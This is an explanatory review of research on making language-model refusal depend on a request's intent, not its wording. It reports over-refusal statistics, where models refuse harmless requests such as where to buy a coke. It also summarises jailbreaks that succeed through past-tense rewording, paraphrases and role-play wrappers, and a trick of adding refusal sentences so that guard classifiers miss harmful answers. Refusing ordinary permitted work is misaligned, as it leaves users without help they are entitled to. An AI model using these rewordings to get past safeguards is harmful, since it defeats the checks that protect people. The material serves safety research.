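# Can refusal be trained to follow the intent of a request whatever its wording?

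## What would it mean for refusal to depend on intent and not on wording?

A language model refuses when it tells a user that it will not help with a request. Developers train models to do this because a model that can draft letters and debug programs can also draft threats and write malware. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) separates defences that training builds into a model, such as refusal, from those outside it, such as filters on its inputs and outputs.

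A model trained to refuse harmful requests may turn one down in plain words but carry it out when the user puts it as a question, in another language or inside a story. A rewording that gets past refusal is usually called a jailbreak. One proposed remedy comes from machine learning research on how to stop models from relying on accidental patterns in their training data. It treats each way of wording a request as a separate set of conditions and trains the model to rely only on what stays constant across all of them. That should be the intent, meaning what the user would obtain if the model fulfilled the request.

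### How models learn to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, which does not teach it to refuse reliably. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes the two training steps that usually follow. In the first, supervised instruction tuning, developers pair each prompt with a good answer, which for a harmful prompt is a refusal, and adjust the model's weights to make that answer more probable. In the second, preference optimization, they train the model on comparisons between answers. Some developers fit a separate reward model to these comparisons and use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that score well. Others adjust the weights directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

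OpenAI's training for its reasoning models o1 and o3 had the same two parts. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company first attached its written safety policy to each prompt, had a model reason about the policy and answer, and used a second model to filter out unsafe answers. It then trained on the reasoning and the answers with the policy removed from the prompts, so that the model would learn to recall the policy unaided. A reinforcement learning stage followed, which rewarded the model for refusing correctly. Even this more elaborate training uses a finite set of prompts, each with a particular wording.

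A model trained this way can err by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. The second error is called over-refusal, which *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines as refusing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that Meta's Llama 2 refused to say where to buy a can of coke. With its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model fully refused 38% of their harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. They attributed this behaviour to oversensitivity to particular words.

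When Cui and colleagues tested 32 models, the ones that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Newer models generally over-refused less than their predecessors, so the trade-off is not fixed. Still, a developer who reports only how often a model accepts toxic prompts, or only how often it rejects harmless ones, has said little about the model.

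### Intents and forms

Here, *z* stands for an intent, *c* for a form, and *g*(*z*, *c*) for the prompt that expresses that intent in that form. The notation follows *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which calls *c* the context. A request's form is everything on its surface: wording, tense, format, language, and any wrapper (text placed around the request, such as a role-play scene).

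As a mild example, one person wants a forged doctor's note to show an employer, which the developer's policy requires the model to refuse. Another wants an honest message telling an employer that they are ill. Each intent can be expressed in the same four forms.

| Form *c* | Harmful intent: a forged doctor's note | Harmless intent: an honest message |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Write a sick note from a doctor I never saw. | Write a message telling my boss I am ill. |
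| Question | Could you write me a sick note from a doctor I never saw? | Could you write a message telling my boss I am ill? |
| French | The instruction, in French | The instruction, in French |
| Play | A scene in which a clerk reads out such a note in full | A scene in which a clerk reads out such a message in full |

The words "in full" matter in the last row because they let the user copy the note out of the scene and hand it in, so the intent is the same even though the form has changed. A scene that only mentioned a forged note would be a different request, because it would give the user nothing to hand in.

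Many authors use "intent" to mean the user's purpose, but it can also mean what the asker would obtain. Yuan and colleagues, who use it in the first sense, give two prompts that ask for exactly the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, and the other sounds slightly more sinister. OpenAI's o3 answered the engineering version in full and refused the other. The engineering version is ambiguous about purpose, so a model trained to judge purpose has little evidence to use. But if intent means what the asker would obtain, the two prompts share one *z*, and o3 made opposite decisions about it.

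OpenAI's remedy was to judge the model's output. In the method it used for GPT-5, the reward for an answer is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. Under the same policy, the model should still refuse a user who says they want to do harm, even when the information alone would be allowed. A stated purpose can therefore change the correct decision without changing *z*, so any definition of intent by outcome is incomplete. The method also allows partial answers, such as a general overview without operational detail, so treating refusal as a yes-or-no decision is a simplification, though a useful one for saying what invariance means.

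### Shortcuts and environments

A model trained on refusals can learn to rely on a request's wording because ordinary training minimises the average error over all the training examples pooled together. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM), where "risk" means expected error. Using any feature that predicts the right answer in those examples lowers the average, even if the feature has nothing to do with why the answer is right.

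In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule a shortcut if it works on data like the training data but fails on data that differ from it. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the positions no longer matched, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. A test set drawn from the same distribution as the training set could not have exposed this, since a network could pass it using either location or shape.

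Refusal data can also let a model learn to respond to wording instead of intent. Xie and colleagues point out that every harmful prompt in AdvBench, a widely used collection from 2023, is an imperative instruction. Suppose a developer takes all its refusal examples from such a collection and its harmless examples from ordinary, more varied conversation. Whether a prompt is a blunt order that names a crime then predicts the correct decision almost as well as whether the prompt is harmful. Testing the model on a held-out tenth of the same data will not show which of the two rules it learned.

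Knowing where each example came from helps to separate intent from wording. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes an imagined classifier for cows and camels that learns to call green landscapes cows and beige ones camels. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another. If the pictures are pooled and shuffled, grass is just a good predictor of cows. Keeping the two sets apart shows that the link between grass and cows varies, which is a reason to distrust it. The paper calls each set of examples collected under one condition an environment. For refusal, the natural choice is to treat each form of request as an environment, with all the instructions in one, all the questions in another, and all the play scenes in a third.

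The aim is then to do well in environments that were absent from training. Arjovsky and colleagues express this as minimising the maximum of *R*ᵉ(*f*), the error of a predictor *f* in environment *e*, over all possible environments, including the unseen ones. For refusal, this means keeping error low even on the worst form of a request that anybody might think of, which is a much harder standard than a low average error over known forms.

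### Three meanings of "invariant"

Proposals to make refusal "invariant" can have quite different properties in mind, and a model can have one without another.

Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the model refuses prompt *x* and 0 if it answers. The decision is invariant when *f*(*g*(*z*, *c*)) = *f*(*g*(*z*, *c*′)) for every intent *z* and every pair of forms *c* and *c*′. In the table, this means that all cells in a column have the same verdict. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) introduces a related formal concept, counterfactual invariance, to make precise the common test of changing an irrelevant part of an input and checking whether the prediction changes.

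**An internal feature may have the same relation to the correct decision in every environment.** The presence of the word "fake" in a request is a poor guide because its relation to the correct decision shifts. Among plain instructions, perhaps 90 in 100 requests with that word should be refused. Among play scenes, which are full of fake beards and fake swords, perhaps 30 in 100 should be. Whether the answer would contain a usable forged document has a much steadier relation to the correct decision. Arjovsky and colleagues propose invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method that looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

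Before a model produces a word, it turns the prompt into long lists of numbers called hidden states. This representation is invariant when the numbers are the same however a given intent is expressed.

A toy example shows how a model can make the same decision about two requests while representing them differently. Suppose the hidden state consists of two numbers, the first recording whether the request is harmful and the second recording its form. The forged note gives (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 4) in its four forms, and the honest message gives (0, 1) to (0, 4). If the refusal decision depends only on the first number, the model decides correctly in all eight cases, although no two hidden states are the same. The model still needs the second number, because someone who asks in French for a message to the boss wants it in French, and a model that had erased the form could not match the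 language.

Real models look more like this toy than like a model with one representation per intent. Wang and colleagues trained a model to behave consistently across variants of a request and measured how far the variants' hidden states lay from their common centre. The average distance fell from 86.5 to 71.5, about a sixth. The model's group accuracy, the share of intents it handles correctly in every variant tested, rose from 14% to 61% on safety prompts of an unfamiliar kind. They interpret the smaller distance as evidence that the model maps different wordings to one underlying intent. The model may have moved in that direction, but most of the spread remained after a large gain in consistency, so that gain can hardly have required a common representation.

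A stable relation does not guarantee the same decision either. Suppose an internal score is either high or low, and in every form nine in ten high-scoring requests are harmful, as are one in ten low-scoring ones. The best rule in every form is to refuse high-scoring requests, but the score can misclassify different requests in each form. The forged note might score high in English and low in French, so the model would refuse to write it in English but would write it in French.

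A looser version of the third property requires only that a feature's overall distribution match across environments. But if four in five of the play scenes in a dataset are harmful and only one in five of the instructions are, a feature that tracks harm perfectly must fire more often on the plays. Forcing the two distributions to match would penalise that feature. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that methods of this kind sometimes enforce "the wrong type of invariance".

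### Refusing everything is perfectly invariant

A model that refuses all eight prompts in the table makes the same decision within each column, as does a model that answers all eight. Always refusing and always answering both satisfy the same-decision condition for every possible form of a request, but both are useless as safeguards. Stable relations have the same problem. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a prediction made from no features is also invariant but has little predictive power.

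In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) observe that training a model to treat all versions of a request consistently does not specify whether it should refuse or answer them. They penalised a model for varying its leaning towards refusal across wrapped versions of the same request. When they added only this penalty to supervised training, the model refused 74.5% of a set of hard but harmless prompts, compared with 25.7% before any of this training. They had to add a second term that pushes the model towards refusing every version of a harmful request and answering every version of a harmless one. Over-refusal then fell to 17.4%.

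So refusal should satisfy *f*(*g*(*z*, *c*)) = *y*(*z*) for every form *c*, where *y*(*z*) is the correct decision for the intent *z*. This condition combines invariance across forms with discrimination between harmful and harmless intents. Invariance is useful because, if a model decides the same way across all forms, getting the plain instruction right is enough to get every other form right, and nobody has to list the forms in advance.

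Group accuracy is a fairly good measure of this joint condition if the tested intents include harmless ones. A model that refuses every prompt in the table scores one intent out of two. A model that gets one form of each intent wrong scores zero, even though it gets six of the eight prompts right.

The standard benchmarks mostly test one half of the condition at a time. Three of them collect harmful requests:

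- AdvBench consists of short harmful instructions, all imperative.
- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours: 200 standard ones modelled on AdvBench and similar sets, 100 that ask for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a supporting passage, and 110 that come with an image.
- SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 topics, and 20 altered versions of every one, including slang, misspellings, persuasion, ciphers and translations.

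Two more look for over-refusal:

- XSTest has 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful counterparts that differ by a minimal edit, such as killing a person in place of killing a Python process.
- OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts that models might refuse, a subset of about 1,000 hard ones, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything.

In the notation above, SORRY-Bench holds *z* fixed and varies *c*, while XSTest holds *c* nearly fixed and varies *z*. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score on SORRY-Bench, so *PsychoSafe* (2026) repeats the advice to pair it with a test of exaggerated refusal. Even this pairing could miss a model that had learned to refuse anything resembling a play. Such a model would look safe on the first kind of benchmark and be penalized very little on the second, because every XSTest prompt is a single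 English question, and Cui and colleagues told the model that generated OR-Bench to avoid fictional framings. Detecting the problem requires harmless requests in the same forms as the harmful ones, as in the right-hand column of the table.

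## How much does refusal change when a request is reworded?

In 2024, putting a harmful request into the past tense was often enough to get an answer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten kinds of misuse, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each as a question about the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings per request and counted an attack as successful if any of them drew an unsafe reply. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered one of the 100 requests in their direct form and 88 in the past tense. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from none to 53. These figures are attack success rates, the share of harmful requests that a model answers when someone rewords or wraps them to get past refusal.

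Comparing 20 attempts with one direct request is uneven, because the rewording model and the answering model both produced somewhat different text each time, so each extra attempt was another chance to get an answer. The first past-tense attempt is a fairer comparison. GPT-4o answered 57% of the requests on that attempt, against 1% when they were asked directly. The other 19 attempts added 31 percentage points.

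### Past tense and future tense

The table shows the share of the 100 requests that each model answered. GPT-4 judged the answers for the first three columns of figures, and Llama-3 70B judged those for the last.

| Model | Direct | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, Llama-3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% | 47% |
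| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% | 51% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% | 50% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% | 66% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% | 65% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% | 56% |

A model's resistance to a different attack did not predict its resistance to past-tense rewording. An older technique appends a machine-optimised string of characters to the request. According to the Llama-3 judge, these strings worked for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on the newer GPT-4o, while the past tense worked for 47% and 65%. OpenAI had apparently blocked one attack without making refusal more robust in general. R2D2, which was adversarially trained against such strings, had the highest past-tense success rate in the table according to the GPT-4 judge.

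By that judge, the future tense worked less well than the past on every model, and hardly at all on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap suggests that unusual phrasing alone is not the cause, since it should make both tenses work about equally well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the refusal examples used in training may include more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more benign. Their experiments do not show which explanation is right. Adding past-tense examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo's training could reduce the success rate of past-tense requests to zero, which suggests that such examples had been scarce.

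The measured success rates depend a good deal on the judge. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the past-tense success rate was 53% according to GPT-4, 25% according to Llama-3 70B and 61% according to a simple rule-based check. The Llama-3 judge had instructions to call an answer unsafe only if it gave specific details, which probably explains its lower figures. The rule-based check was crude. It counted 34% of GPT-4o mini's replies to the *direct* requests as successes, while the other two judges counted 1%. The judges agreed more on which models were safest than on the percentages. Among the eight models that all three judges scored in the main experiment, each judge ranked Llama-3 8B safest and Claude second. However, Llama-3 8B had a system prompt that encouraged refusal, and it also refused 19% of a set of borderline but harmless requests, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

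A more basic difficulty is that the past tense can change what the user is asking for. A request for a forged doctor's note becomes a question about how people forged such notes, and a full answer would describe a method without giving the user a note. When intent is defined as what the user would obtain, the two requests have different intents. The change of tense makes much less difference if the original request was already about a method.

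The results fit this distinction. The attack worked well when a request called for fairly generic knowledge but was sometimes less effective when it called for something highly specific, such as a poem glorifying a particular event. When asked for an article, OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, often gave general information about how to write one instead. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that many of these answers would be less useful to an attacker and that some do not meet OpenAI's own definition of a jailbreak. The two models' success rates of 84% and 78% therefore overstate how often users got what they had originally requested. The other models' rates may also be overstated, though probably by less, since the o1 models tended to give less specific answers.

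### Ordinary paraphrases

People who want the same thing rarely use the same words, and few would think to ask about the past. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) tested rewordings closer to everyday ones. They had GPT-4o write about a thousand paraphrases of each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, without asking for wording that would get past a model's refusal. They then gave the paraphrases to six models at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model always choose its most probable next word.

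They also ran a control, repeating the original wording 100 times with some randomness switched on. GPT-4o answered none of the 100 original requests when asked once and only three within 100 repeats, but for 67 of them at least one paraphrase got an unsafe answer. The paraphrases had ten times as many chances, but extra attempts are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Mistral 7B, by contrast, answered 35% of the original requests at the first attempt and 70% within 100 repeats, so anyone trying to misuse it could often succeed by repeating the same words.

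On average, about 22 in a thousand paraphrases of a request succeeded on GPT-4o. Ten or more succeeded for 38 of the requests, and a hundred or more for only six. Someone who asks once will therefore nearly always be refused, but someone who tries a thousand versions will get through on two requests out of three.

Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the newer models they tested had seen the JailbreakBench requests during training. If so, GPT-4o's clean score of zero on the original wordings partly measures memory.

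The same study had higher success rates with natural-sounding questions that were related to the original request and included details from a possible harmful answer. At least one such question worked for 89 of the 100 requests on GPT-4o. An earlier version of GPT-4 was tested under a stricter rule, which required a question to succeed in at least three of four tries. The rate there was 82%, compared with 41% for plain paraphrases.

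These questions are weaker evidence about wording, because a question that already contains part of an answer may ask for something narrower or milder than the original request did. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate fell as an automatic measure rated the questions closer in meaning to the original. Some of the extra success may therefore come from changing what is requested. But the success rate was still close to 80% at a fairly high level of similarity, so changes in meaning can hardly explain all of it.

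The subject of a request mattered as well as its wording. Paraphrases got past the earlier GPT-4 for 80% of the requests about malware and hacking, but for only 10% of those about disinformation or physical harm. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a similar split when they put requests in the past tense. This worked almost every time on malware and fraud for most models, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. They suggest that requests in those last three categories contain more telltale words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal. Physical harm does not obviously fit this explanation, and neither study tested the explanation directly.

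### Getting every version right

Group accuracy gives no credit for a partly correct set, because an attacker needs only one version of a request to work. Wang and colleagues measured it for seven released models to compare them with the models they trained. Their safety groups start from AdvBench's harmful instructions. Each group includes both formats whose answers a program can check, such as multiple choice, and open-ended prompts that use common jailbreak wrappers, so its versions differ in form much more than paraphrases do.

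OpenAI's GPT-5.2 responded correctly to 84.23% of the individual prompts but got only 18.27% of the groups entirely right. This looks like a collapse, but some simple arithmetic produces nearly the same number. Suppose a group has ten variants, the model has an 84.23% chance of getting each one right, and the errors are independent, meaning that a failure on one variant makes a failure on another no more likely. The chance of getting all ten right is then

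0.8423¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

Wang and colleagues do not state how many variants each group had, so the figure of ten used here is inferred from their percentages. With 104 groups, ten is the smallest group size that fits the safety scores of all seven released models to within a hundredth of a percentage point. If that is right, GPT-5.2 got 876 of 1,040 prompts and 19 of 104 groups right. The last column below gives the results of the same calculation for every model.

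| Model | Prompts right | Groups entirely right | Expected with ten independent variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.28% | 26.92% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.23% | 18.27% | 18.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.38% | 5.77% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 73.17% | 6.73% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.65% | 2.88% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 65.19% | 0.00% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 60.96% | 0.00% | 0.7% |

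Any model that makes mistakes on single prompts will do worse when it has to get a whole group right, so low group accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model is especially vulnerable to rewording. GPT-5.2's score also fell on mathematics problems without jailbreak wrappers, from 97.26% of prompts to 80.53% of groups.

The safety scores do rule out the ideal case, in which GPT-5.2 decides on intent alone. A model that did this could still misjudge some intents, but it would misjudge them in every form. With 84% of prompts right, it would fail all ten variants of about 16 requests in 100 and none of the others, so its group accuracy would also be about 84%. GPT-5.2's group accuracy is far lower, because it mishandles at least one variant of most requests that it handles correctly in another form.

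The close match in the table could also come from errors that aren't independent. A model that handled eight of the ten forms perfectly and failed on the other two for the same 79 requests in every 100 would get 84.2% of prompts and 21% of groups right, which is close to GPT-5.2's result. Its developer could work on those two forms, whereas a model with independent errors is unreliable on all of them. Scores for each form would distinguish the two cases. So would giving the model the plain request ten times, since a model that sometimes fails at random will also fail on repeats of the same words.

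For a given average error rate, group accuracy is higher when errors cluster on particular intents. Addepalli and colleagues' results show this clustering in GPT-4o. If each paraphrase had had an independent 2.2% chance of getting past refusal, almost every one of the 100 requests would have had at least one success in a thousand tries. In fact, 33 had none, while six had a hundred or more. The average failure rate would therefore have been a poor guide both to the requests that were refused under almost any rewording and to those that got through easily.

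The ranking of the commercial models is less certain than the general pattern. On a second safety test set, which Wang and colleagues built with different generating models and procedures, GPT-5.2 got 26.47% of groups right and GPT-5 got 17.65%, reversing their order. With only about a hundred groups in each set, gaps of this size are weak evidence that either model is steadier. Google's two models scored almost the same as before, at 6.86% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 2.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the safety groups all start from harmful instructions, none of these scores measures how often the models refuse harmless requests in the same forms.

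### The model and the filters around it

When a model has input and output filters, a user who gets no help may not know whether the model or a filter was responsible. The o1 models had input filters when Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested them in 2024. The filters blocked 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense versions, so they did not remove the sensitivity to wording. They also contributed, along with the model's training, to o1's very low compliance rates for direct requests.

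OpenAI has since published, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), jailbreak tests run without the safeguards it uses in production. One test used a fixed set of prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, which attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that was not used to generate Astra's training data. This tests generalization better than new prompts from an attacker used in training would, and OpenAI reports high refusal rates on it.

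OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This comparison may overstate the improvement. According to the system card, earlier models score low on the fixed set partly because its prompts were designed to beat them, and the same could be true of the cybersecurity tests. The 91.5% rate also applies only to single requests. If an attacker had ten independent tries, each with a 91.5% chance of refusal, Astra would refuse all ten only about 41% of the time.

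OpenAI measured this kind of repeated pressure in a second test, using adaptive attacks, in which attackers converse with the model, read its answers and change their approach to find that model's failures. When attackers get *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, which is as strict as group accuracy. Astra did better than earlier models, even though the attackers were quite different from those used in its training. It also refused fewer harmless requests in OpenAI's other evaluations, so the gains do not seem to come from refusing more requests overall.

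Neither test holds the intent fixed while changing only the form, so the results cannot be compared directly with the 18.27% for GPT-5.2. They show that a recent model withstands many more attacks than its predecessor, but they do not measure how often it would refuse a request in one wording and grant it in another.

In the next release, filters hid a drop in the model's own refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of several versions of the model with different safeguards. With the biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused the requests in one benchmark on biological misuse, although GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions before its release. Every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so a tester with access only to the finished product would have seen nothing wrong. After SecureBio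 reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the benchmark even without the filters.

OpenAI also found "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in its own testing, according to a company statement reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It responded by adjusting both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz considers the problem only partly mitigated. A model can refuse more jailbreak prompts after such a change and still answer the same request differently when it is reworded.

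## What do models learn from examples of refusal?

A model may answer a reworded harmful request because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but still doesn't refuse. These failures need different fixes, but both can start in the training data, where each example links refusal to everything in a request, not only to the part that makes it harmful.

### Harmless phrases that come to elicit refusal

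A user might open politely and then ask for help making a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. Only the pretence is objectionable, but training a model to refuse this request also pairs refusal with the polite opening and the wish to make a video. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless cues that remain in a harmful training example once the harm is removed.

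To collect triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful request and rewrite the request around them. A request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o answered it.

They then trained a version of Llama-3 8B that had rarely refused anything, minimising

α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with answers).

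With α = 1, the model refused every trigger, but it also refused 96% of requests only loosely related to them, so it may have learned to refuse nearly everything. The result with α = 0.2 is more informative, because the model refused 71% of the triggers, up from 4% before training. It refused just as many when GPT-4o reworded the triggers but kept every entity and action. The rate fell to 64% when GPT-4o could drop one element, and to 45% for much looser versions. The model had therefore learned something broader than exact phrases. It was refusing based on the subject matter of the harmful examples, which is still a shortcut, since that subject matter was harmless.

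The remedy is to pair the triggers with helpful answers and use them as the harmless half of the training data. A trigger is almost identical to the harmful request it came from except in intent, so the wording they share no longer predicts whether the model should refuse. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset.

| Llama-3 8B version | Before training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with triggers |
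|---|---|---|---|
| Hard harmless prompts refused (OR-Bench) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| General queries refused (Koala) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

Training with triggers kept the model from refusing school mathematics, but it still refused most of the hard harmless prompts and answered more harmful requests than the Alpaca version did. The harmless examples had to match the harmful ones closely. When each training trigger could lack one element, refusals of general queries rose to 54.56%, almost the Alpaca level. The SORRY-Bench test used only plain requests, so it does not show whether the model would still refuse harmful requests that had been reworded. The scoring also relied on stock refusal phrases and would have missed refusals in unusual words.

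### Classifiers that take refusal language as a sign of safety

Safety classifiers, or guards, are separate models that label prompts or answers as harmful or harmless, and they can learn a similar shortcut. Developers often build their training data by collecting harmless answers from models that refuse and harmful ones from models that don't. Feng, Zang and colleagues audited two such datasets in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026). All 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix are labelled "unharmful", and only 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train are labelled "harmful".

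An answer can contain both a refusal and harmful content, so Feng and colleagues added a stock refusal sentence to the start of harmful answers. They counted a failure if any of three refusal sentences changed a guard model's label from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they repeated the test with three other sentences, one of which stated the capital of France. They tested nine guard models, including five whose training data they could trace.

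| Guard | Training data | Verdicts changed by refusal sentences | Verdicts changed by control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

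These percentages are shares of all the harmful answers, including those a guard had missed from the start. WildGuard caught only 67.38% of the unaltered answers, so adding refusal sentences made it miss about 56% of the answers it had caught. Its error rate also rose as the added sentence became a more complete refusal, from 4.63% for a two-word fragment to 21.35% for a full refusal and 37.72% for a refusal with an apology.

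Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers, many of which explain a danger or offer other help instead of just refusing. This variety may explain why guards trained on Aegis2 did better, but the guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

Feng and colleagues also identified small sets of internal components associated with the shortcut in seven of the guards and switched them off, which cut the average failure rate from 16.39% to 3.44%. In the five guards that also label refusals, the F1 score for recognising genuine refusals, which combines missed cases and false alarms, changed by at most about two percentage points. A guard can therefore still detect refusals while relying on them much less as evidence of safety.

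### What a direction is

Behavioural tests can show that a model relies on the wrong cue, but not what it has represented before deciding. For that, researchers examine its hidden states. The model has one for each token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, and one can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A "direction" is a line through that space along which some property changes. The usual way to find one is to subtract averages:

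**r** = (average hidden state for harmful requests) − (average hidden state for harmless requests).

The difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless requests depends on which requests are chosen. In the toy model from the first section, a hidden state consisted of one number for harm and one for form, with the forms numbered 1 to 4. If harmful and harmless requests both use all four forms equally, the difference is (1, 2.5) − (0, 2.5) = (1, 0), which reflects only harm. If all the harmful requests are instructions, form 1, while the harmless ones still use all four forms equally, the difference is (1, 1) − (0, 2.5) = (1, −1.5). This direction still separates the two groups, but it reflects form more than harm.

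Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculated such differences between harmful and harmless requests for 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They tested the candidate directions by changing the models' hidden states and selected the one with the strongest effect on refusal. Adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

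Later work found several such directions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals over hate speech and replies to incomplete questions. They compared the directions by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Typical values were only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering with any of the directions, by adding it to the hidden states as the model ran, had much the same effect on how often the model refused. At high strength on Gemma 2 9B, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection or a statement that the model has no body.

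Joad and colleagues explain this with a set of internal features shared by many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a style or subject. Steering a model along any of the directions makes it refuse more in general but does not help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Recognising harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. In a LessWrong post about the paper, they explain that they examined hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the formatting that follows it, just before the answer begins. The hidden states at the end of the instruction grouped requests by whether they were harmful. Those at the end of the formatting grouped requests by whether the model would refuse, so a harmful request that the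 model answered was grouped with harmless ones.

Steering along either direction can produce refusals, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left the "No" in place. This is good evidence that the directions do different things, although "No" in this test is an answer to a question, not a refusal to answer it.

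For some jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal as a detector, and it correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion on the Qwen2 model. Llama Guard 3, a dedicated guard model, correctly classified 17.8%.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, isolated the part of each harm signal that was specific to one category of harm and added it to the hidden states for harmless instructions. In an extreme case, the signal for hate and harassment in Qwen2.5 7B increased judgments that the instruction could cause harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of the instructions. But across the 11 categories, signals that had a larger effect on judgments of harm usually caused more refusals, with a rank correlation of 0.82 in the same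 model.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in a middle layer of a multilingual model, the harm direction for English had a cosine of 0.90 with those for several Indian languages. But the change in hidden states that accompanied refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer. The model could therefore represent harm similarly across languages and still refuse harmful requests less reliably in some of them.

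Models may also learn to recognize harm and to refuse at different stages of training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 from before and after post-training, the stage that teaches it to behave as an assistant. The cosine similarity between the two checkpoints was 0.757 for the model's representation of moral content, but only 0.155 for its refusal direction. Examples of refusal seem to have taught this model a new response more than a new understanding of harm.

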